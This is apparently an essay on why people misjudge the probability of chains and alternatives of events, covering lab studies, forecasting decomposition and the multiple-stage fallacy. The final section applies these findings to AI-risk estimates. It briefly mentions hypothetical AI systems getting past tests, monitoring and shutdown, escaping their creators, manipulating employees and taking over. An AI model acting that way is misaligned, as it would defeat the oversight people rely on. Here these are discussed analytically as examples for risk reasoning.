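| Three quarter-black spinners all land on black | 1.6% | 25% | 11% | Said 13% on average |
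| Three blues from a jar that is 90% blue | 73% | 90% | 68% | Did not overestimate |

The first two rows show Bar-Hillel's bets. Noise pulls estimates towards 50%, but can't push them past 50% as long as people read more memories correctly than incorrectly. The noise model therefore predicts that at least a narrow majority will choose correctly, but most of Bar-Hillel's participants chose wrongly in both bets. Averaging and anchoring both predict these mistakes. A defender of the noise model can reply that the participants never estimated the chance of winning and just picked the bag that offered better odds on each draw.

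The spinner results are harder to explain with the noise model. People judged single spinners so accurately that their error rate must have been below about 1%. Explaining their answers for three spinners would require an error rate of about 12% when the spinners were a quarter black and 29% when they were half black. A model with one error rate for every chain can't produce that pattern.

Costello and Watts could answer that their model describes memory, and these people were looking at the spinners. Zhu and colleagues also treat coins, dice and roulette wheels as separate cases, where people may be able to calculate the answer. But if these models don't apply to spinners, something else must explain some of the largest errors in the experiments.

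A mixture of methods would explain the average answers fairly well. If about half of the participants repeated or averaged the component probabilities and the other half multiplied them, the average answers would be about 31% for the half-black spinners and 13% for the quarter-black ones, compared with actual averages of 34% and 13%. People also differed widely in the Basel experiments, where some students multiplied and others averaged, but this doesn't prove that Fischhoff's participants divided in the same way.

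The result for the jar of blue balls, from the experiment by Abel and colleagues, counts against averaging. Averaging gives 90% for three blues and multiplying gives 73%, so any mixture of the two would put the average estimate above 73%. But people didn't overestimate this chain. A pull towards 50% could explain why.

The first Basel experiment gives direct evidence of such a pull. Students who had watched draws from a box with 95% solid marbles put the chance of a solid marble at 83% on average, and the chance of a striped one at 24% instead of 5%. These errors nearly cancel when we average across all the marbles, which is why the students' estimates for single marbles seemed so accurate. Two boxes held 5% striped marbles, and the average estimates for them were 24% and 27%. A student who multiplied those figures correctly would still put the chance of two striped marbles at 6.5%, when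 the true chance is 0.25%. The same student would put the chance of two solid ones at about 68%, when the true chance is 90%.

### How often people commit the fallacy

Both explanations are hard to reconcile with how much the rate of conjunction fallacies varies. Costello and Watts describe a 1996 study by Fisk and Pidgeon in which up to 85% of people committed the fallacy when one event was likely and the other unlikely, but as few as 10% did when both were unlikely.

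Neither averaging nor the original noise model explains the full range of rates at which people commit the conjunction fallacy. If people average the components' probabilities and then make random errors, they should commit the fallacy at least half the time, because the average is above the probability of the less likely component and only some of the errors will push the estimate below that. In the original noise model, the expected estimate for a chain is never higher than the expected estimate for its component, so random errors can produce the fallacy at most half the time.

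Costello and Watts therefore added an assumption, that people make slightly more mistakes when they check a memory for two things at once. Suppose the error rate is 10% for a single event and 12% for a chain of two independent events, one of which has a 5% chance. The expected estimate for that event is 14%. If the other event has a 95% chance, the expected estimate for the chain is 15.6%, so most people will commit the fallacy. If it also has a 5% chance, the expected estimate for the chain is 12.2%, and most people won't. Zhu and colleagues get the same effect by assuming that people collect fewer samples for a compound event because each sample takes longer to check.

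The extra assumption is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to refute because researchers can choose the second error rate to fit the data. It also weakens the prediction that the four estimates will cancel out. If compound estimates are noisier, they move closer to 50% than component estimates do, which is the direction of the discrepancy for Tom and Rick.

Supporters of averaging can point out that people often give a chain the same probability as its less likely component, which doesn't count as a fallacy. In Fisk and colleagues' first study, this happened in 19% of judgements, even excluding cases where people gave all three events the same number. When both components are unlikely, people may round a weighted average down to the lower one. With components of 5% and 8%, for instance, the average is 5.6%, and many people would say 5%.

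If the fallacy comes from random errors, people whose answers vary more should commit it more often. Nilsson and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two in either round of their first experiment, with correlations of 0.00 and 0.08. This is a problem for the original noise model, but less of a problem for the later version, in which a person can have a steady bias. In that version, someone who draws on many memories will give similar answers each time, but the extra mistakes will still push their estimate for the chain above their estimate for its component.

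The averaging and noise explanations also differ on whether the relationship between the components should matter. If people average, only the components' separate probabilities should affect their answers. Yet in Tversky and Kahneman's health survey problem, people committed the fallacy half as often when the age and the heart attack belonged to different men. Costello and Watts argue that noise can account for this kind of effect. A man over 55 is more likely to have had a heart attack, so when both facts concern one man, the chance of both is closer to the chance of a heart attack alone. Random errors can then more easily make the combination seem the more likely of the two.

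But Costello and Watts also describe an experiment by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen (1991) in which the relationship didn't seem to matter. People committed the fallacy just as often for statements that joined facts about two people, such as Linda's feminism and Bill's jazz playing, as for statements about one person. That result fits the averaging explanation and is hard to reconcile with the idea that people choose the combination because it describes Linda better.

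### Newer models and direct comparisons

Zhu and colleagues found that their Bayesian sampler and Costello and Watts's noise model can be told apart because they sometimes predict different average judgments of conditional probabilities, though they predict the same ones for chains and alternatives. In the noise model, a person judging the chance of frost given ice checks memories for both and can misread either. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only icy days and checks them for frost, which is no harder than judging a single event.

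Zhu and colleagues compared the models in two experiments with closely related events, for which the models' predictions differ most. In the first, 59 people judged pairs such as "icy" and "frosty". The Bayesian sampler predicted the average answers better. Which model best matched the spread of individual answers depended on how many samples the researchers assumed people take.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a later version of the model, which also assumes that each imagined case resembles the one before. Someone who starts with an extreme case will therefore stay near it for a while, and if they stop early, their estimate will depend on where they started. *Noise in Cognition* gives this as a possible explanation of anchoring, and attributes the conjunction fallacy to the correction for small samples. The models' performance supports separate explanations for the two errors.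 The newer model no longer reproduces the conjunction fallacy when the correction is removed, and no longer reproduces anchoring when the samples are independent of one another. However, the anchoring in these comparisons is the influence of an earlier decision on a later estimate, not the influence of a component's probability on the estimate for a compound event.

Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) proposed a rival model, the quantum sequential sampler, in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*. It uses the mathematics of quantum theory but doesn't assume that the brain relies on quantum physics. In such models, considering one question changes a person's state of mind before the next, so someone who first thinks of Linda as a feminist may then find it easier to imagine her as a feminist bank teller.

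Huang and Busemeyer compared the noise model, the Bayesian sampler and the quantum sequential sampler on what they describe as the largest dataset of probability judgements so far. They also used scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. People with higher scores committed fewer fallacies, and the quantum model captured this trend best, although it too had limitations. All three models combine a theory of probability with some form of sampling or noise. The comparison left out averaging and anchoring, so we can't tell from it whether they would have done better or worse.

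### What the explanations imply for longer chains

Most of these comparisons involve only two events, but the explanations' predictions differ more as a chain gets longer. If ten independent stages each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 35%. With a 10% error rate, the noise model predicts an estimate of 38%, while averaging predicts 90%. With twenty stages, the true chance falls to 12% and the noise model's prediction to 20%, while the average stays at 90%.

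Under the noise model, the expected estimate differs from the true probability by d × (1 − 2P), which can never exceed d. A person with a 10% error rate will therefore be at most 10 percentage points too high on average, however many stages there are. Ten points is still a very large relative error if the true chance is 0.1%. Under averaging, the error has no such limit and grows with every stage.

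The little evidence there is on length doesn't fit a small amount of noise. Irvine's mock jurors gave almost the same probability for a case with four elements as for one with two, which is what averaging would produce, although some may have been following their understanding of the law. For three half-black spinners, the average answer was more than 20 percentage points too high, and noise could explain that only with an error rate of nearly 30%. Noise seems most useful for explaining why people who rely on memory avoid very high and very low numbers. It can't easily explain the largest errors in chains whose components people can see.

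## What changes when the stages are multiplied explicitly

In explicit decomposition, a forecaster estimates the probability of each component and then calculates the probability of the whole event. In an unaided judgement, the forecaster estimates the probability of the whole event intuitively. The students in Basel made smaller errors for pairs once they could see their own estimates for single marbles, and calculating with the right formula removes the combining error. But the answer then depends entirely on the component estimates, and multiplication can turn small errors in them into a large one.

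### How small errors build up

Suppose that each of six stages has a 90% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. The chance that all six succeed is 53%. A cautious forecaster who puts each stage at 80% and multiplies correctly gets 26%, about half the true figure. Lowering the estimate from 90% to 80% doubles the estimated chance of failure at each stage.

Inflated estimates for alternatives cause the opposite problem. If an outcome can happen by seven independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 30%. A forecaster who puts each route at 10% gets 52%.

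Relative errors compound in a chain. The cautious forecaster's estimate for each stage is eight-ninths of the true probability, so over six stages the product is 0.49 times the true product. For alternatives, doubling every route's probability at most doubles the total.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when the stages are multiplied. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that two components that are each 20% too high make a product 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. The errors of a forecaster who is cautious about everything don't cancel, because they are all in the same direction.

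Whether calculation helps therefore depends on what caused the original error. Two of the explanations for people's errors, averaging and noise, imply opposite conclusions. The table assumes that the averager estimates each component correctly and that the person with a noisy memory misreads 10% of memories.

| Event | True chance | Averager, unaided | Averager, calculating | Noisy memory, unaided | Noisy memory, calculating |
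|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of six stages at 90% each | 53% | 90% | 53% | 53% | 30% |
| At least one of seven routes at 5% each | 30% | 5% | 30% | 34% | 65% |

Explicit calculation completely removes the error of the person who averages. The person with a noisy memory starts out nearly right but ends up far off, because noise lowers each 90% to 82% and raises each 5% to 14%, and the formula compounds those errors.

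Similarly, with Fischhoff's spinners, people's direct estimates of the chance of at least one success in twelve were much closer to the truth than the figures implied by their own estimates for each set.

### When the stages share an unknown

A forecaster can estimate every stage correctly on its own and still get the chain badly wrong. A new company, for example, might have to pass six milestones. If customers like its product, it has a 95% chance of passing each one, and if they don't, it has a 50% chance. Nobody knows yet whether customers like the product, and the two cases are equally likely.

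Before the company starts, its chance of passing any particular milestone is 72.5%, the average of 95% and 50%. Multiplying that figure by itself for all six milestones gives 15%, which is too low. If customers like the product, the chance of passing all six is 73.5%, and if they don't, it is 1.6%. The correct overall chance is the average of those two figures, 38%.

The first calculation fails because each success is evidence that customers like the product. A company that has passed five milestones almost certainly has a product that customers like, so its chance of passing the sixth is much higher than 72.5%.

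| Milestone | Chance that customers like the product, given success so far | Chance of passing this milestone, given success so far | Chance of passing every milestone up to this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 66% | 79% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 85% | 49% |
| 4 | 87% | 89% | 44% |
| 5 | 93% | 92% | 40% |
| 6 | 96% | 93% | 38% |

The third column contains the conditional probabilities that the product rule requires. They rise with every success, even though the milestones don't get easier.

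A shared unknown has the opposite effect on alternatives. Suppose seven dangers each have a 20% chance of ruining a building if its foundations are bad, and no chance if the foundations are good. If good and bad foundations are equally likely, each danger has a 10% chance on average. Treating the dangers as independent gives a 52% chance that at least one ruins the building. The actual chance is 79% with bad foundations and zero with good ones, which averages to 40%.

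In both cases the safest method is to do the whole calculation separately for each possibility and average only at the end. This works if the forecaster has noticed the unknown, but vague unknowns are easy to miss, such as how competent an organisation is or whether the forecaster's general picture of the subject is right.

### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, then editor-in-chief of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver's article listed six stages that Trump would have to survive. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces Silver's explanation that the 2% came from assuming a 50% chance at each stage, which gives 1.6% over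 six stages.

By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, then implied a 74% chance that he would win the nomination. Silver's assumption of a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages implied 25%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, used this case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies them to reach a misleadingly low figure. He attributed the error to three faults.

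The most important error is failing to condition on the earlier stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a Trump who had already won in several states. Even a forecaster who knows to do this may not adjust enough, because an imagined surprise changes our minds less than a real one.

The market price is good but not conclusive evidence of this. The 25% was an average over all the ways Trump might have survived four stages, including narrow escapes that would have left his campaign weak, while the market price reflected only what had actually happened. But for 25% to be the correct average, cases as favourable as this one could have made up at most about a third of the total.

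People also avoid probabilities close to one. Yudkowsky noted that a 74% chance of passing the last two stages requires something like 90% for one and 80% for the other, and that both figures would have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them. A forecaster who never goes above 80% can't give a ten-stage chain more than an 11% chance. If an event with a 90% chance is divided into ten equally likely stages, each stage needs a probability of about 99%, and a forecaster who gives each one only 95% will put the event's chance at 60%.

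Dividing a stage into smaller ones shouldn't change the overall probability. A stage with a 50% chance can be split into two with about a 71% chance each. But if the forecaster finds 71% too high and gives each half 60%, the combined probability falls to 36%. Adding stages can therefore make an outcome look less likely, and Yudkowsky warned that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to keep adding them.

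The third fault is to leave out other ways of reaching the outcome. Multiplying gives the probability that all the listed stages happen, which equals the probability of the outcome only if the outcome needs all of them. Suppose the listed chain has a 20% chance of happening and, if it fails, the outcome still has a 10% chance of happening some other way. The outcome then has a 28% chance overall. Yudkowsky thought this fault played little part in Silver's forecast. Arbital later noted that Trump won enough delegates to make the expected convention fight unnecessary, so the sixth stage never took place. Removing that stage raises Silver's figure only from 1.6% to 3.1%.

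Trump's victory doesn't by itself prove that 2% was too low, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Silver later wrote, in an article that *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes, that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Six equally likely stages give a total of 10% to 15% if each has a chance of about 68% to 73%. Raising each stage from 50% to roughly 70% makes the nomination about seven times as likely.

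### Is it really a fallacy?

The product rule is valid for any events and any number of stages, so if the answer is wrong, either one of the probabilities is wrong or the outcome didn't require all the stages. A reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" could refer either to these specific mistakes or to any use of stages. Yudkowsky did object to the method as a whole and recommended that nobody use it.

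The post's other target was Jeff Kaufman, who had used about 30 probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) works. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman replied to each charge in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

Kaufman had stated that every probability was conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong. For instance, the chance of the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. Kaufman had considered other routes to revival and found none nearly as likely as the main one. The scepticism was not motivated either, since Kaufman had chosen a threshold in advance and would have signed up if the estimate had exceeded it. Kaufman conceded that the first version had too many categories for "other" problems, which together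 had a 75% chance of causing failure.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can condition properly on so many stages. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post calculated that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds of someone developing the technology for revival. A forecaster would have to work out such reasons and adjust the probability of every later stage to account for them. Kaufman agreed that this is a weakness of the method and a reason to take its results less seriously.

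*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) makes the stronger claim that multiplying conditional probabilities gives systematically low answers. The shared-unknown calculation gives a reason to expect this. Forecasters who have been surprised at three stages in a row should suspect that their whole view of the subject is wrong, and give more weight to people who expected those results. Most will find it easier to revise one fact at a time, which would leave their estimates for the later stages too low.

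But two examples chosen by a critic can't show whether forecasters usually go wrong in this way. Kaufman asked for more examples, and offered conversion funnels as a case where the method works. To predict what share of its website's visitors will buy something, a business estimates the share who complete each step, then multiplies these shares together. Kaufman wrote that this does much better than guessing the final figure. However, the business can calculate the conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who finished one step went on to finish the next, while someone forecasting a unique event has to estimate them without such counts.

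Multiplying doesn't make a forecast cautious, either. A forecaster who assigns 50% to each of six stages out of ignorance ends up 98% confident that the outcome won't happen.

### Adding routes instead of stages

The same mistake in reverse makes an outcome look too likely when someone lists many routes to it, gives each a small but inflated probability, and combines them into a large one. Some people are reluctant to give a probability as low as 0.5%, particularly for a danger they have just heard described in detail, just as others are reluctant to go as high as 99%.

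If a forecaster never gives any stage or route a probability below 5% or above 95%, an outcome described as a chain of 20 stages can't get a probability above 36%, while the same outcome described as something any of 20 independent routes could cause can't get one below 64%. The forecaster is equally cautious in both cases, so the description alone determines whether the outcome seems unlikely or likely.

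Each of Yudkowsky's faults has a counterpart when alternatives are combined. A person who ignores a shared unknown will estimate too low a probability for a chain of events and too high a probability for a set of alternatives, as in the company and building examples. Motivated believers can add routes as easily as motivated sceptics can add stages. They may also list the same danger twice under different names. If a list includes a 10% risk of a factory fire and a 10% risk of a halt in production, but only the fire would halt production, treating the two as independent gives a combined risk of 19% instead of 10%.

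A forecaster who forgets a route to an outcome will underestimate its probability, and one who forgets a necessary stage will overestimate it. People who disagree about an estimate therefore have to argue about whether each stage is necessary, whether each route is separate, and what the individual probabilities should be. Pointing out that the event is a chain, or that it has many routes, is not enough to settle the dispute.

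### Does decomposition make estimates more accurate?

Researchers have rarely tested the method on forecasts of events. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted in niplav (2024), found that only a few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with direct forecasts from a control group. Much of the better-known evidence concerns quantities, such as sales, rather than probabilities.

In one of the clearest experiments of this kind, MacGregor and Armstrong randomly assigned 280 people to estimate either a quantity directly or its parts, which the researchers then multiplied. An error of 2 in the table means the typical answer was twice or half the true value.

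| Quantity | True value | Error, direct estimate | Error, multiplied parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
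| Pairs of athletic shoes made each year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents each year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made each year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide each year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six very large quantities and worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a gain of about 20-fold for the large quantities, but they calculated it by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing the errors gives a median improvement of about four-fold, which is still substantial.

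Decomposition failed on the Argentine question because people disagreed as widely about the parts as about the total, so the parts were no easier to estimate, and their errors in the parts didn't cancel. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that decomposition is worth using when the whole is hard to judge and the parts are easier. Fischhoff's rarest spinners meet that condition, since people judged each spinner well and the combination very badly. The later stages of an unprecedented event may be no easier to judge than the whole.

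They also expected people to have trouble with very small numbers, such as one in 10 million, but they tested only large ones. Decomposition didn't make people much better at judging their own accuracy either. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. For people who estimated the parts, the figures were 33% and 9%.

*Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) cites a review of 16 forecasting studies in which decomposition always improved accuracy. In the eight that measured the improvement, it reduced error by 35% on average. These results are more favourable than those of the experiment with 280 people, but a study can show an overall benefit even if decomposition made estimates less accurate on some problems. Some of the benefit also has little to do with splitting up a judgement. In their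 own test on US hotel sales, Tessier and Armstrong separated the current level of sales from future changes, then improved the estimate of the current level by averaging a survey with a statistical model.

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. Probabilities calculated from conditional ones, using a related event, were more accurate than the students' direct answers and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. A second study of probabilities reached a different conclusion.

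The standard way to bring in a related event B is

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

This is a weighted average, so if B has a 60% chance, a ten-point error in P(A | B) moves the answer by only six points, and an error in the other conditional probability may offset it. The researchers attributed the improvement to smaller random errors and fewer extreme answers. Neither benefit is reliable in a long chain, where multiplication compounds shared errors and produces extreme answers.

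The closest test of multiplying the stages gave a less encouraging result. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) asked 36 people to forecast real events and compared their unaided forecasts of compound events with forecasts calculated from their own individual and conditional probabilities. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, came no closer to happening 70% of the time. They also did no better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't.

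Wright and colleagues had expected people to forecast simple events better than compound ones, but found very little difference. This is surprising given the large errors with spinners and marbles. People who follow real events may have a sense of how likely the whole outcome is, which nobody has for three spinners. But the study, with 36 participants, was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from calculating.

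More recent experiments have used AI systems, which can answer hundreds of questions quickly. In 2024, niplav had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. GPT-4 either gave a probability immediately or listed the necessary conditions, estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied. The multiplied forecasts scored better, with an average log score of −0.206, compared with −0.439 for the direct ones, where zero is perfect. niplav had put a 75% chance on the direct forecasts doing better.

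However, GPT-4 had to write only the number when answering directly, so it had room to reason only in the other condition. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, an earlier version of niplav's review, had raised the same problem with human forecasters, who usually think harder when they have to split a question up. niplav guessed that multiplying pushes probabilities too low, but that the extra thought more than makes up for it.

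Another possible explanation is that when most questions resolve as no, lowering every forecast can improve the score of a forecaster who says yes too readily, without any better understanding of the events. Only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as yes, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*.

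Bosse and colleagues ran a larger experiment on 500 questions about events in late 2025. An AI system wrote three to five smaller questions for each, then researched and forecast them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecasts with and without this work. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.132 with the work and 0.141 without it. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts that used the smaller questions scored better 94.4% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

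In this experiment, Gemini 3 Pro read the smaller forecasts as background and then judged the whole question without multiplying their probabilities. This avoided compounding their errors, but the model could still combine the parts badly. It also had more research to draw on, some of it two days newer. The improvement is therefore evidence for investigating the parts of a question before answering it, but little evidence about whether multiplying their probabilities would have given a better answer.

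## Which way the errors push unaided judgements of AI risk

In September 2026, a debate among AI researchers about the chance of human extinction reached the general public. Axios reported an online panic over estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Some people calculate such figures stage by stage, but anyone can also estimate them by feel. If people judge AI risk the way they judge chances involving marbles and spinners, the direction of their error will depend on how they picture the catastrophe.

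### Four descriptions of two situations

Suppose five things each have an independent 20% chance of going wrong. Someone who averages the probabilities will say there is a 20% chance that all five go wrong and a 20% chance that at least one does. The table compares these answers with the correct ones.

| How the person pictures it | Their answer | Chance of catastrophe this implies | Correct chance of catastrophe | Error |
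|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs all five to go wrong | Catastrophe: 20% | 20% | 0.03% | Too high |
| Catastrophe happens if any one goes wrong | Catastrophe: 20% | 20% | 67% | Too low |
| A good outcome needs all five to go right | Good outcome: 80% | 20% | 67% | Too low |
| A good outcome happens if any one goes right | Good outcome: 80% | 20% | 0.03% | Too high |

These are only two situations, each described twice. If a catastrophe needs all five things to go wrong, any one of them going right prevents it. If one thing going wrong is enough to cause one, a good outcome needs all five to go right.

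For example, a dangerous AI system might cause a catastrophe only if it gets past its developer's tests, then the monitoring, and then every attempt to shut it down. This catastrophe is a chain of events, and any one of the three defences is enough to prevent it. Alternatively, a rogue AI, an AI-designed virus and an automated war might each be enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case a good outcome requires humanity to avoid all three.

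The person who averages gives the same 20% in both situations, although the catastrophe is about 2,000 times as likely in one as in the other. Someone who anchors on 20% and adjusts a little does slightly better, but errs in the same direction as the averager in each situation.

The noise explanation doesn't support this table. If noise pulls estimates towards 50%, the direction of the error depends on how likely the catastrophe is, regardless of whether it requires a chain of events or could happen by any of several routes. Suppose there are seven independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1.5% chance, for a total of about 10%. Someone who averages the chances will say 1.5%, while someone who misreads 10% of their memories will say about 18%. So people who picture many routes to disaster might underestimate or overestimate the danger, depending on which explanation is right.

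Real disasters also tend to mix the two structures. An EA Forum post contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which a catastrophe requires all of six conditions, with Nate Soares's view that any of several conditions could cause one. The post treats both as simplifications, since a disaster might happen if A and B both occur, or if C does.

The direction of the error can then depend on the number of routes. Suppose each route requires three independent steps, each with a 40% chance, so that any one route has a 6.4% chance of being completed. With five independent routes, the chance of a catastrophe is 28%, and with ten it is 48%. Someone who averages the chances of the steps and then of the routes will say 40% in both cases, which is too high for five routes and too low for ten. The two errors nearly cancelled out in Fischhoff's twelve sets of spinners, which also combined chains with alternatives.

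### Detailed stories of the future

Writers on AI have mostly used the finding that people overestimate chains of events to criticise detailed stories. Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Burdensome Details* that adding a detail can make a story more convincing even though it makes it less probable. If a futurist describes a nanotechnological war that starts when China rejects an arms control agreement, we should ask how the futurist knows it will be China. Evidence for one part of the story doesn't support the rest.

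Yudkowsky also suggested a way to correct for this by feel. The reader gives each claim a number of bits of "absurdity", where each bit halves the probability, and adds them up. If one claim has one bit and another has four, the pair has five, which is a probability of about 3%. This method is for readers who find a story too convincing. Adding bits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and Yudkowsky later warned against multiplying many stages, but that warning is about forecasters who have already listed the stages and given each one too low a probability.

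One reader replied that people usually offer a detailed scenario as an example of the kind of thing that could happen. Nobody who learns about reckless science from *Frankenstein* expects those exact events. Something like the story can be far more likely than the story itself.

The same issue came up in arguments over *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. A fictional company builds a series of increasingly capable AI systems that speed up AI research, and in the darker of the two endings, the AIs have replaced humanity by 2035. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, compared the story's appeal to the Linda problem and called it "a house of improbable longshots". If the story needs eight independent steps and each has a 5% chance, which Marcus considered generous, the chance of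 the whole story is about 1 in 26 billion.

That figure depends heavily on the steps being independent, which Marcus assumed for simplicity. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI progress is so fast that each step becomes 90% likely, and that otherwise each step has about a 0.5% chance. Each step still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of all eight is now 2%, more than 500 million times Marcus's figure.

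Marcus used only the finding about chains, to dismiss the ending. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads and which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, applied similar reasoning to the story's dates. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) called the scenario unrealistically smooth, because the real world would produce surprises such as a war or a major terrorist attack. Adding specific surprises would make the story more realistic but less likely to come true, since those particular events probably won't happen. MIRI considered a loss of human control at the end of 2027 more likely than any other particular story. But it expected surprises to cause more delay than acceleration, and put the median date at around 2030 or 2031.

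Even the most likely story can have only a 2% chance of happening, and many other stories can lead to the same ending. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* (2025) similarly accepts that every detailed prediction contains errors but calls the scenario one of the most realistic of its kind.

A story can also leave out a step it needs. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that the AI 2027 scenario implicitly assumes the leading AI will rapidly gain "godlike economic and destructive powers". A reader who doesn't notice an assumption can't judge the story less likely because of it, however well they understand probability.

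Stories of this kind do reach people. *The 99th percentile illusion in AI* (2026) describes Citrini Research's speculative account of AI-driven economic disruption, which drew millions of views and coincided with movements in financial markets. But we don't know whether readers thought the whole story more likely than its parts or had simply learned of a danger they hadn't considered.

### Many routes and long reassurances

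Kaj Sotala responded to the problem of burdensome details by describing many different scenarios. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala accepted that critics were right to object to the standard story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world, but argued that other things could go wrong instead and that any of them could be disastrous.

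An AI might not need to escape, for instance. Its owners might release it because of competition, criminal aims, ethical conviction or confidence that it was safe. It might also stay officially confined but give a company such good advice that no employee dared to reject it. It wouldn't have to be superintelligent either, if it was good enough at something like cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people.

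In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala argued that AI could cause a catastrophe in any of several ways, but did not measure whether people underestimate these alternatives. The concern was that focusing on one scenario makes people miss the others, as people overlooked reasons a car might not start when a diagram left them out. Sotala also broadened the outcome to include catastrophes that kill ten million people or more, and considered AI systems that are far from superintelligent. Some of the extra probability therefore comes from counting more outcomes as catastrophes, and readers can't add that part to an estimate of extinction risk.

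Yudkowsky (2008) had used both findings a decade earlier in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He called human extinction within a century a disjunctive event because any of several dangers could cause it, including one nobody has foreseen. He added that a list of alternatives makes for an "awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy", which may be one reason futurists prefer a single story.

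Yudkowsky cited a 1993 study by Johnson and colleagues as evidence that a narrower danger can seem worse than a broader one. The study asked business students who were about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, one group would pay $17.19 to cover the flight home, another $13.90 to cover both flights, and a third $7.44 to cover the entire trip. The broadest policy covers everything the others do, so it should be worth the most. But the prices may reflect how frightening a flight feels to the students as well as how dangerous they think it is.

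The finding about chains also applies to reassurances. Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who says a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one could lead to extinction. If each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. A listener who finds each claim convincing may feel about 90% safe. The extra detail makes this listener underestimate the danger, whereas in a takeover story it makes a reader overestimate it.

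Eli Lifland raised a related concern about framing in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Lifland argued that Carlsmith's model may lead people to underestimate the risk because it focuses on avoiding a catastrophe, and preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

The laboratory findings suggest that this change could backfire for unaided judgements and lower estimates of the risk, because reaching a safe state sounds like a chain of successes, and people tend to overestimate the probability of such chains. The new question could still raise estimates if it reminded people of requirements they had overlooked. Lifland's complaint is easier to support when people assign a probability to each stage and multiply, because multiplying cautious figures makes the catastrophe look too unlikely.

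Anyone who knows about these errors can find one to use against an opponent. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky warned readers to check their own arguments as carefully as other people's, because learning about biases makes people reason worse if they look for biases only in claims they dislike.

### Do people judge AI risk like marbles?

In the marble and spinner experiments, people could see or were told the probability of each component. Nobody can supply those probabilities for AI, so people may anchor on something else, such as a risk estimate of 10% or 20% they have seen in the news. This would pull their estimates towards the published figure whether they picture a chain of events or a set of alternatives.

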